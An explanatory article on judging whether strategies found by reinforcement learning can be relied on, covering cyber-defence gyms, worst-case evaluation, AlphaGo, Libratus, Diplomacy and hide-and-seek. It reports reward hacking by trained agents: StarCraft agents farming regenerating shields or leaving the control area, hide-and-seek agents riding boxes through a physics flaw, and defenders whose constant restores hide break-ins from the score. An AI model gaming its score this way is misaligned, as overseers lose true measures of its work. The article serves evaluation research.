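# Unexpected learned strategies in games and security: how to tell whether they can be relied on

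## What a learned strategy is and what it means to rely on one

A learned strategy is a pattern of play or defence that a computer system finds through training or search, without a person specifying it. Such systems play chess, Go and poker, defend simulated computer networks and look for weaknesses in ciphers, and some of their strategies surprise the people who built them. Relying on such a strategy means expecting it to keep working when someone is trying to make it fail, which is a stronger demand than expecting it to keep scoring well.

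In network defence, for example, many organisations already automate part of their response to intrusions with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known warning sign appears. Learned defenders are still a research subject. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write that they know of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning, and that almost all the evidence that one could work comes from simulators and small test networks.

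### Reinforcement learning on a network of three machines

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a numerical score. For example, an office network might have three machines, or hosts: a laptop, a file server and a server that runs the factory floor. At each step, a defending program, called the agent, receives an observation consisting of one bit per host, where 1 means that the monitoring tools have detected a break-in. The agent then takes an action, either leaving everything alone or restoring one host from a clean copy. Restoring a host removes an intruder but interrupts whoever is using the machine. The agent then receives a numerical reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving everything alone. After a set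 number of steps, the episode ends, the network resets and a new episode begins.

The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Suppose the observation is 0, 1, 0, so that only the file server shows a break-in, with ten steps left and no further attacks coming. A policy that ignores the alarm receives −1.9 at every step, or −19 in all. A policy that restores the file server at once receives −1 for that step and 0.1 for each of the other nine, or −0.1 in all. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random, runs it through many episodes, and adjusts it so that actions followed by higher totals become more likely. The total is usually discounted, as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

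The program learns, without being told, to restore a machine when an alarm goes off, because that rule scores best under these particular numbers. If the designers had set the penalty for restoring at 25, the best-scoring policy in the example would leave the intruder where it was.

Three bits allow only eight observations, so the whole policy fits in a short table. CAGE 2, a public competition in network defence that researchers still use as a benchmark, has a network of 13 hosts. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) puts its observation at 52 bits and its list of possible actions at 145. Fifty-two bits can form about 4.5 quadrillion patterns, too many for a table, so a neural network is used instead, and nobody can read the policy's rules directly from the network.

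The bits also record detections rather than break-ins, so a bit stays at 0 when the monitoring tools miss an intruder. This problem is called partial observability. The agent must act on an incomplete picture of the network, and it may need to remember earlier observations to act well. In *SoK* (2026), McFadden, Foley and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security and found that 40 did not fully address the problem.

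Researchers train a defensive agent in a cyber gym, a simulated network with built-in scoring, because an agent that learns from its mistakes cannot be allowed to make them on a working network. A red agent attacks, a blue agent defends, and green agents stand in for ordinary users whose work the defence should not disrupt. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), each agent in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE competitions, receives only part of the network's state. Usually only the blue agent learns. Hicks and colleagues point out that the field has settled on a fairly narrow version of the task, in which the blue agent faces one or more attackers with fixed strategies.

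### Self-play and search

In board games the opponent usually learns too. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play by agents' interactions with copies or past versions of themselves. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and, during training, independently discovered openings that human players had developed.

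AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations before each move. Its neural network proposes promising moves and estimates which side has the better position, so the search can skip most other moves. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and lost no games.

A policy that trains by playing against itself can fit itself too closely to its own habits, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes as overfitting. OpenAI ran into a form of this problem with the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the company had its system play 20 percent of its training games against past versions so that it wouldn't forget how to beat varied opponents. Past versions widen the range of opponents,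 but they all come from the same system's training.

Chess is also an easier setting than a computer network. Bates and colleagues observe that real attackers do not take turns, that much of the network is hidden from the defender, and that the defender never reaches a point where it has won.

### Average case and worst case

Whether a defence works depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model states what the attacker knows, what they can do and what resources they have. For the office network, it might state that the attacker wants to stop the factory server, has a copy of the trained policy, can attempt one break-in per step, and can practise against the copy for a month. This threat model does not include bribing an administrator, so a successful bribe would not show that the defence fails against this attacker, though it might well show that someone chose the wrong threat model.

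*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a security claim without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. It also advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-standing rule in cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. The rule allows small secrets such as keys, if the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. A trained policy makes a poor secret on both counts, since retraining takes time and every response gives an observer some information about the policy.

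Write V(π, a) for the expected score of policy π against attacker a. Average-case performance is the mean of V(π, a) over the attackers that someone has tried. Worst-case performance is the lowest value of V(π, a) over all the attackers that the threat model permits. (Game theorists use a related measure, exploitability, for what a best-responding opponent gains compared with the value of the game.)

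A learned strategy can do much worse against an opponent it wasn't trained on. McFadden and colleagues trained a defender against B-line, a scripted attacker that heads straight for the critical server, and it scored −19.0 on a scale where 0 is perfect. The same defender scored −104.1 against Meander, a script that tries to take over the whole network on the way. Part of that drop is because Meander is a harder opponent, since even a defender trained against it scored −61.0. The first defender lost the other 43 points or so because it had trained against B-line instead of Meander.

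Rice and colleagues saw a larger change with KEEP, one of the two reference defenders for the CAGE 4 benchmark. It scored −187 against the standard attacker and −1116 against an attacker they had adjusted by hand to move faster and do more damage with the same list of actions. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), every defender's score fell significantly when the attacker was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Each of these lower scores comes from an attacker that somebody happened to build, and another attacker might lower it further, so none can be treated as a worst case.

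Bates and colleagues report the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes as well as the overall mean. This is an improvement on reporting the mean alone, but the red agent follows the same script in every run, so neither figure measures how the strategy would do against a more difficult opponent.

Security depends on the worst case because the attacker chooses the input. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault. That failure rate might be tolerable if only chance could trigger the failure, but an attacker who finds a bad input can use it every time.

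### Four activities that share the name verification

People use "verification" to mean at least four different activities, so a claim that someone has "verified" a policy means little until you know which one they did.

Testing means running the system under chosen conditions and watching for faults. Finding n failures shows that at least n exist, but security requires showing that at most n exist, as Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*.

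Measuring a strategy's worst case means searching for the conditions that harm it most, rather than testing it under chosen conditions. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes searches that took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. The agents matched human performance on average at finding a goal in a maze, but failed on some surprisingly simple mazes. A weak search underestimates how badly a strategy can do. The measured worst case equals the true one only when the opponent's best response can be computed exactly.

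A proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the policy must always or never do. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the basic form as a trained policy, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A solver looks for an input in the set that leads to a forbidden output, or shows that none exists. On the office network, the specification might be that the policy never leaves things alone while the factory server's bit is 1. Four of the eight observations have that bit set, so trying all four shows whether the policy meets the specification. With 52 bits there are too many observations to try, so the solver has to check whole ranges of inputs at once.

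The proof covers only the property. It would still hold for a policy that restores the laptop while the factory server is under attack, and it does not cover intruders that the monitoring misses. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate. A proof about whole episodes has to include a model of how the network and the attacker behave, and it does not hold if that model is wrong.

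A user can check a system's output without examining the system itself. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) study programs that return a witness, an easily checked proof, with each answer. In their first example, a program decides whether the points of a diagram can be coloured red and green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The witness is the colouring if one exists, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user can check either witness without trusting the program. A decision to restore a server seldom comes with such a witness, because whether it was right depends partly on what the attacker does next.

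An explanation, meaning an account of why a strategy works, is a separate matter. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two of the top entries in CAGE 2. About 65 to 70 percent of the Restore actions were used on hosts where the intruder had only ordinary user access, and where Remove, which carries a smaller penalty, would have worked as well. The winning entry spent about 56 percent of its actions on Remove, but less than 0.5 percent of those were on a host where Remove could help. Neither habit was visible in the scores. Findings like these don't limit what an attacker can gain, but they suggest to a tester which weaknesses to probe and help show which features of the simulated network the strategy depends on.

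### The asymmetry between attack and defence

If a red agent reaches the factory server once in a faithful copy of the network, that is enough to show that the attack works, and a sceptic can repeat the run. In an unfaithful copy, the run may show only a fault in the simulator. A defence has to hold against every attack that the threat model permits, including those nobody has thought of, and repelling a hundred thousand attacks does not show that it will. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because one has to show that no attack succeeds. This requirement applies whether a person or a training run produced the defence.

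The asymmetry does not prove that defenders must lose. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers an infinite list of possible attacks and defences that can each cover only finitely many of them, so any fixed defence misses some. But if only finitely many attacks matter, and the defender at some point repairs the defence against each one without undoing earlier repairs, the defence will eventually cover them all. The result does not establish when this will happen, and a real defender rarely has the complete list.

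### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check the simulator and the score first. A strategy that wins through a programming error, or through reward hacking (getting a high score without accomplishing what the score was meant to measure), needs no further study. The next step is to search for a worst-case opponent, because finding one damaging opponent can save the work of trying to prove a false claim. Properties that survive this search are worth trying to prove. If a proof isn't feasible, it may still be possible to check the system's outputs one at a time.

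It is best to look for an explanation after that, once there is a behaviour worth explaining, though doing so will often lead the investigator to rerun a test. The last step is to decide which actions the system may take on a live network without a person's approval. A defender that has faced only scripted attackers might reasonably be allowed to raise alerts, but letting it take the factory server offline would require much more evidence.

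## How training arrives at strategies nobody planned

Early in training, a policy acts almost at random and occasionally does something no competent player would do. If the score happens to rise, the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action, and later episodes contain variations on it. In self-play, the opponent soon gets practice against a successful trick, so the policy has to improve the trick or find another. Over millions of episodes, this can produce strategies far from anything a person had in mind, and training can keep them even if nobody understands them.

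### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

A simulated game of hide-and-seek shows the rounds of adaptation unusually clearly. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40 percent of each episode. At each step after that, the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward specifically for using the boxes or ramps.

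| Episodes so far | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter out of boxes and lock it in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
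| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. A real box wouldn't do this, but the simulation's rules allowed it.

Locking the ramps kept the seekers out for about 270 million episodes. Someone who stopped the run at 300 million episodes could truthfully have reported that the defence had lasted nearly 200 million episodes against an opponent that was learning throughout. The seekers learned a strategy that beat it after another 80 million episodes.

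Whether a counter-strategy turns up also depends on how the training is set up. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less from one episode to the next, fewer of the six stages appeared, and runs that learned from smaller batches of experience never got as far as locking the ramps. So if no opponent in a training run defeats a strategy, the reason may be that the run was too small or too uniform to produce one. (In cyber gyms, attackers have learned in a similar way to avoid decoy machines.)

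### How search finds moves that the policy rates as unlikely

The hide-and-seek agents act directly on the output of their policy. DeepMind's Go programs search first, as AlphaZero does, and the search can settle on a move that the policy alone would almost never play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how this works in AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result between −1, a loss, and +1, a win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network estimates the result there. At every step along the line, the simulation picks the move a with the highest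 value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average of the estimates the search has found so far after move a, or 0 if it has not tried the move. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and only two moves matter. The network gives the usual move a probability of 0.5 and an odd one 0.0001, and the average for the usual move stays at 0.1. The odd move then scores 0.0001 × √N, which does not pass 0.1 until N is about a million, so a search with 1,600 simulations never tries it.

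To prevent this, the program mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the probabilities for its next move during training games. If the noise raises the odd move's probability to 0.05, the search tries the move after about 15 simulations. The search soon drops it if the positions beyond it are bad. If they are good, with an average of 0.6, about 98 percent of the 1,600 simulations go to the odd move, and the program will almost certainly play it.

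After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the share of simulations each move received, and its estimate of the outcome is closer to the actual result. The odd move now starts with a higher probability, so the next search explores its consequences further. This cycle repeats over millions of games.

Search also makes the network much stronger after training. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

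### Move 37 and move 78

An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned first from human experts' games and then from self-play. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and its 37th move in the second game is the most famous surprise in computer Go. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, includes an account by David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team. He recalls that some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone.

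Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's Move 37. Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the search must have found very high values for the positions after the move to outweigh such a low starting probability.

AlphaGo won that game, but one win is weak evidence that a particular move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)*, published in 2019, provides better evidence with an analysis by KataGo, a later Go program. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo also learned through self-play, so the two programs might share a blind spot. Even so, agreement from a separately trained program is stronger evidence than the commentators' astonishment, which mostly showed that the move was outside what they had been taught.

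In the fourth game, the only one Lee won, Google gave his move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and commentators called it brilliant. AlphaGo had held a strong position until then but made a mistake on its next move. But Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, later reviewed the game and became convinced that move 78 "didn't actually work" (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). In his view, it succeeded only because AlphaGo didn't find the correct reply.

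The search formula may explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for Lee Sedol's wedge. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, on a Go forum, Uberdude pointed out that a move rated below 1 in 10,000 would have come up in few of AlphaGo's simulations before Lee played it, so the program had done little work on the replies. This is a plausible reconstruction, not DeepMind's own finding. If it is right, a search that can discover unlikely moves for its own side can still neglect an opponent's unlikely moves, and opponents may look for them deliberately.

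### Corner patterns that came and went

Over centuries, Go players have developed standard corner sequences called joseki. AlphaGo Zero began training without having seen any of them. Silver and colleagues trace its corner play over a run of about three days and 4.9 million games. (In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver places this in the program's longer run of 40 days.) After three hours, the program captured stones greedily, like a beginner. After ten hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. It eventually found five common human joseki, and at 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also use. Later it preferred a previously unknown variation.

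The self-taught program did not converge on human play. At the end of the run, its network's first choice matched the professional's move in 49.0 percent of test positions. A network with the same design that had learned from human games matched it in 54.3 percent, but the self-taught program had been beating that network since its first day of training.

There is strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero played well. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, and after the 40-day run it beat AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games, by 89 to 11. Professionals now study and use some of its joseki. But these results are for whole games and do not show that any one corner sequence is best. The opponents in both matches were also closely related programs. Silver and colleagues included games against human professionals when they calculated the ratings, because AlphaGo's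 ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. The weak sequence of the tenth hour illustrates the same problem, since it had also prevailed in the program's games against itself.

### Libratus and the overbet

In poker a player must also hide information. If a player bets heavily only with strong cards, opponents learn to fold, so the right action with a given hand depends partly on how often the player takes the same action with other hands. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top specialists. Its most striking habit was the overbet, a bet larger than the pot. Its co-creator Noam Brown recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, or one and a half times the pot if they felt adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around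 $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

Libratus has no neural network in Brown and Sandholm's original paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as a neural-network agent. It used an improved form of counterfactual regret minimization, in which the program plays against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better or worse each action would have done than its average result at that decision point. Suppose it starts by choosing at random among folding, a normal bet and an overbet, and these would have earned −1, +2 and +5. The average is 2, so the regrets are −3, 0 and +3, and the program will overbet more often when the situation comes up again. Its simulated opponent updates its regrets the same way and learns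 when to call, which lowers the value of careless overbets. The strategy averaged over all these games approaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to go through even once. Brown and Sandholm therefore solved a smaller version in advance, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a limited set of bet sizes, most of them simple fractions or multiples of the pot. People and earlier poker programs had a large part in choosing those sizes. Self-play determined how often to make each bet, and with which cards.

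From the third betting round on, Libratus solved the rest of the hand live, in finer detail than its precomputed strategy. A solution that assumes the opponent will follow the precomputed strategy can be exploited by an opponent who doesn't. So for each hand the opponent might hold, the solver lets an imaginary opponent either play on or take the amount that hand would have won against the precomputed strategy. The new strategy has to limit the opponent's winnings with each hand to about that amount or less. If the estimates of these amounts are off by at most Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy available for that part of the game.

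An enormous bet can be sound if the player making it bluffs at the right rate. Suppose the caller's hand beats a bluff and loses to everything else. Calling a bet of 10,000 into a pot of 100 means risking 10,000 to win 10,100, which breaks even if 49.8 percent of such bets are bluffs. For a bet the size of the pot, the figure is 33 percent. If a player bluffs at exactly the break-even rate, the caller does equally well by calling or folding. A player who bluffs more often loses money to people who call. Brown says good players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players who went all in for no reason.

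Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet). HPCwire's *CMU Paper Reveals Libratus Winning Poker Strategy* (2017) puts the total at $1.8 million in chips. The match was a harder test than most because the professionals had 20 days to adapt, a prize that depended on their results and, according to Brown, a log each evening of every hand the program had held. Overnight, Libratus also added responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. The result supports the strategy as a whole but doesn't show how much the overbets contributed, though Brown says they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

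### Naval Germany and the abandoned homeland

In the board game Diplomacy, players command the European powers before the First World War and all move at the same time. In the Gunboat version they may not communicate, so each has to guess the others' intentions from their moves. Meta AI's 2022 program for this version is called Diplodocus. The account of its play in *AI Finds A Way* comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on its sister program, Cicero.

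Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus opened by building fleets and attacking Scandinavia. Fleets are almost useless for defending Germany, and the plan fails if France attacks from the west. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because a Germany full of fleets did not look like a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It moved into territory that was easier to defend, later fought its way back home, and finished in a very strong position.

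Zijlstra has adopted part of this approach and now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia when under attack, instead of protecting his home territory first. He says this helped him match the program's results for much of one tournament. He still avoids the full German opening, even though he suspects it would improve his average, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. This is one expert's testimony, and it doesn't show how the opening would do against French players who expected it.

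### Expected return and the safety margin

Dharna and colleagues suggest that such play looks reckless to experts because reinforcement learning favours whatever has the highest expected return, while people give extra weight to the worst outcome and keep a safety margin. They apply this explanation to both Diplodocus and Libratus.

It fits Diplodocus well. Suppose the naval opening is worth 60 points if France stays away and 0 if it attacks, while the ordinary opening is worth 40 if France stays away and 30 if it attacks. The naval opening scores higher on average if France attacks in fewer than 40 percent of games. But a French player who had studied the program would attack every time.

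Unlike the naval opening, Libratus's strategy does not depend on an opponent failing to notice something. Its method looks for the strategy that loses least, on average, to the best possible opponent. Brown and Sandholm write that, to a first approximation, Libratus did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because doing so would have left it open to exploitation. Its results can still swing widely with the cards. If Brown is right that strong human players avoided overbetting because they associated it with weak players, their reluctance was not simply a safety margin.

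A greater appetite for risk can't explain unexpected moves in Go. A game is worth +1 or −1 whatever the margin, so if the chance of winning is p, the expected return is 2p − 1. The move with the best expected return is therefore always the move with the best chance of winning, and a cautious player with the same estimates would choose it too. AlphaGo played Move 37 because it evaluated the position differently from human players.

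Training on average results can favour a defence that occasionally fails badly, so a network defender needs to know what triggers the failure. Suppose one learned defence loses 1 point on 99 days out of 100 and 200 points on the remaining day, while another loses 4 points every day. Training prefers the first because its average loss is only 2.99 points a day. If hardware faults cause the bad day, an organisation that can absorb an occasional loss of 200 points might reasonably prefer it too. But an attacker who can cause the bad day may do so every day.

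Doubling the penalty for the bad day to 400 would raise the first average to 4.99 and reverse the choice, but only if the bad day occurs in training about as often as it should. A loss that no simulated attacker ever causes adds nothing to the average, however large the penalty. The hiders in Baker and colleagues' arena built shelters that seekers could enter with a ramp for about 75 million episodes, and this did them little harm until the seekers learned to use one.

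## Checking that the strategy is not an artefact of the simulator or the score

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the score rewards behaviour its designers didn't want. In the other, the simulator allows something its designers didn't intend, as when the seekers in the hide-and-seek game rode on boxes.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, each learned agent controls one unit in a small battle. Agents in this benchmark have exploited both the score and the simulator. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's hit points or shields. Some enemies have shields that grow back, so the agents learned to stop attacking these enemies until their shields recovered, then shoot the shields down again. In experiments without this reward for damage, the agents learned to walk out of the area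 where the simulator gave them control of their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing.

McFadden and colleagues describe a hypothetical network defender that locks every account. It would do very well under a score that counts only break-ins, but nobody could work.

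An investigator can look for such faults in five steps:

1. Read the reward.
2. Look for events that the score misses.
3. Change the simulator's assumptions.
4. Compare the policy with random actions.
5. Repeat the training with new random seeds.

It makes sense to do these checks in roughly this order, because reading the reward requires only the documentation, while repeating the training can take a lot of computing.

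### Read the reward

The reward assigns a number of points to each event it covers, and some of these numbers may be odd. In CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points per step for each user machine that the attacker controls and 1 point per step for each enterprise server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine and 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the critical server.

Under these penalties, a defender loses as many points by restoring a laptop as by leaving an intruder on it for ten steps. But the attacker has to take a user machine before it can reach the servers. Bates and colleagues argue that the penalties therefore push defenders towards restoring servers and neglecting the machines where attacks begin. Defenders trained with this reward restored enterprise servers about 57 times in an episode of 100 steps and user machines about 16 times. Those trained with a simpler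 reward that did not penalise restoring restored servers 3 times and user machines 63 times.

For each term in the reward, it helps to ask what the easiest way to earn it would be. In StarCraft, that would have been shooting the same shield repeatedly. It also helps to ask what the reward leaves out. Hicks and colleagues warn that without simulated users, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that severely disrupt normal traffic. The defender that locks every account is an extreme case.

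### Look for events that the score misses

In most cyber gyms, the attacker and the defender each act once per step, and the gym calculates the reward after both have acted. Suppose the attacker holds two machines, takes a third, and then loses one when the defender restores it. The gym records two machines for that step, although the attacker briefly held three.

Bates and colleagues correct for this with what they call the ground-truth score, which is the larger of the two counts:

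score = max(machines held during the step, machines held at its end) = max(3, 2) = 3

A lower score is better. Calculating the score requires information from inside the simulator that a defender on a real network wouldn't have, so it can be used only for evaluation.

The correction makes a large difference in Yawning Titan, a deliberately simple gym. In the version that Bates and colleagues used, the machines form a line, and the attacker always enters at the same one. It attacks in 90 percent of steps, and every attack succeeds. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in some experiments, place a decoy. The researchers trained one group of defenders with a reward of +1 for each step that ended with a clean network. When the attacker moved first, these defenders earned the full 100 points in 100 steps, even though the attacker held an average of 0.9 machines over those steps.

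The defenders managed this by restoring a machine at every step, which undid each break-in before the gym counted it. No policy could have done better under these rules, because the attacker strikes nine times in ten and always succeeds. But someone who saw only the reward would conclude that the network had stayed clean. The reward did not penalise brief break-ins or constant restoring, although on a real network an intruder might need only a moment to copy a file, and constant restoring would be a serious nuisance to users.

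Hicks and colleagues recommend recording what happens on the network separately from the reward, including how often the attacker strikes, which machines it attacks and where the defender uses its actions. In StarCraft, watching a few battles was enough of a check.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Most cyber gyms use a dense reward, which adds a penalty or bonus at almost every step. A sparse reward is zero except in a few situations. Dense rewards usually speed up learning because the agent gets constant feedback, but someone has to choose the size of each penalty and bonus.

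Bates and colleagues used the ground-truth score to compare defenders trained with different rewards in Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with some errors corrected. For each reward and setting, they trained 25 defenders and tested each one over 1,000 episodes. For Yawning Titan, they wrote a simplified and deliberately charitable version of the usual dense reward. The "worst outcome" in the table is the loss of every machine in Yawning Titan and the disruption of the critical server in MiniCAGE.

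| Reward | Yawning Titan: mean machines held | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: mean machines held | MiniCAGE: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: hits on critical server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 for a clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse: +1 for a clean network, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Sparse: −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
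| Usual dense reward | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

In Yawning Titan, the attacker controlled an average of 2.00 machines when the defender was trained with the best sparse reward, compared with 6.21 with the dense reward. The worst 5 percent of results show a similar gap. However, sparse rewards do not always help. Defenders whose only reward signal was a penalty for the worst outcome performed worst, because as a defender improves, it meets that outcome less often and has less to learn from. Sparse rewards might also work less well outside these gyms, where each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network and the agent can find the reward almost immediately.

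The MiniCAGE results are much less favourable. The averages are close (1.29 for the simplest sparse reward and 1.41 for the dense one), and their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5 percent of results, the attacker held 3.11 machines under the sparse reward and 2.02 under the dense one. It also disrupted the critical server about nine times as often under the sparse reward (0.28 times per episode against 0.03). When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, the sparse reward again had the better average (1.48 against 1.57) but did worse in the worst 5 percent of results (2.97 against 2.32).

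Bates and colleagues say in their abstract that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies. Their evidence supports this for Yawning Titan, but their own measure of risk contradicts it for MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two simulators. In an appendix, they suggest two possible explanations for the worse tail risk in MiniCAGE. The defenders may not have explored enough during training, which further tuning might fix. Or the best way to protect the critical server may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker stuck there, a strategy they consider untenable on a real network.

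Some evidence supports that second explanation. Under the dense reward, the attacker had full control of an enterprise server 21.80 times per episode, compared with 1.31 under the simplest sparse reward. The defender trained on the sparse reward kept the attacker mostly on user machines. With this defender, the attacker also gained full control of the critical server less often (0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12) but disrupted that server more often. Which defender is safer therefore depends on what the organisation fears most. On this evidence, a factory that loses a lot of money whenever production stops should prefer the dense reward, while a company whose enterprise servers hold customer records might prefer the sparse one. The ground-truth score can't show which is safer for a given organisation because it gives a laptop and the critical server the same weight.

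Penalising an event in the reward doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will avoid it. The table also shows that defenders that lost a point for each hit on the critical server, on top of the reward for a clean network, let through 2.56 hits per episode, about nine times as many as defenders without that penalty.

A sparse reward also does not protect against faults in the simulator. The StarCraft agents that left the control area were not rewarded for damage, but they still found a way to win without fighting.

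### Change the simulator's assumptions

The order in which the two sides move is an obvious assumption to change. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE under different orders, then switched the order in testing. The attacker's script stayed the same. A perfect score is 0.

| Order in training | Score when the defender moves first | Score when the attacker moves first |
|---|---|---|
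| Defender first | −17.2 | −72.7 |
| Attacker first | −21.0 | −15.8 |
| Random order | −19.9 | −28.4 |

A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it did so and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first performed best when the order changed. Their worse score, −21.0, was better than the −28.4 of defenders trained on a random mixture of the two orders. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that training under the less favourable assumption can work better than training under a mixture.

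Bates and colleagues' action counts for Yawning Titan show that turn order can determine a strategy. Defenders trained with the simplest sparse reward placed decoys at more than 99 percent of steps when they moved first, but when the attacker moved first, they placed none and restored a machine at every step. A researcher who had looked at only one order might have announced the discovery of a powerful decoy or restoring strategy without realising that the turn order had produced it.

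When the order of moves is random, the attacker sometimes acts twice before the defender can respond. This raised the average number of machines held to 4.50 under the best sparse reward and 13.24 under the dense one. Bates and colleagues recommend testing with a random order by default.

Published descriptions disagree about which side moves first in the original MiniCAGE. McFadden and colleagues have the defender moving first in their main text but the attacker moving first in their appendix. Bates and colleagues also have the attacker moving first. Anyone comparing two published scores should check the code for the move order.

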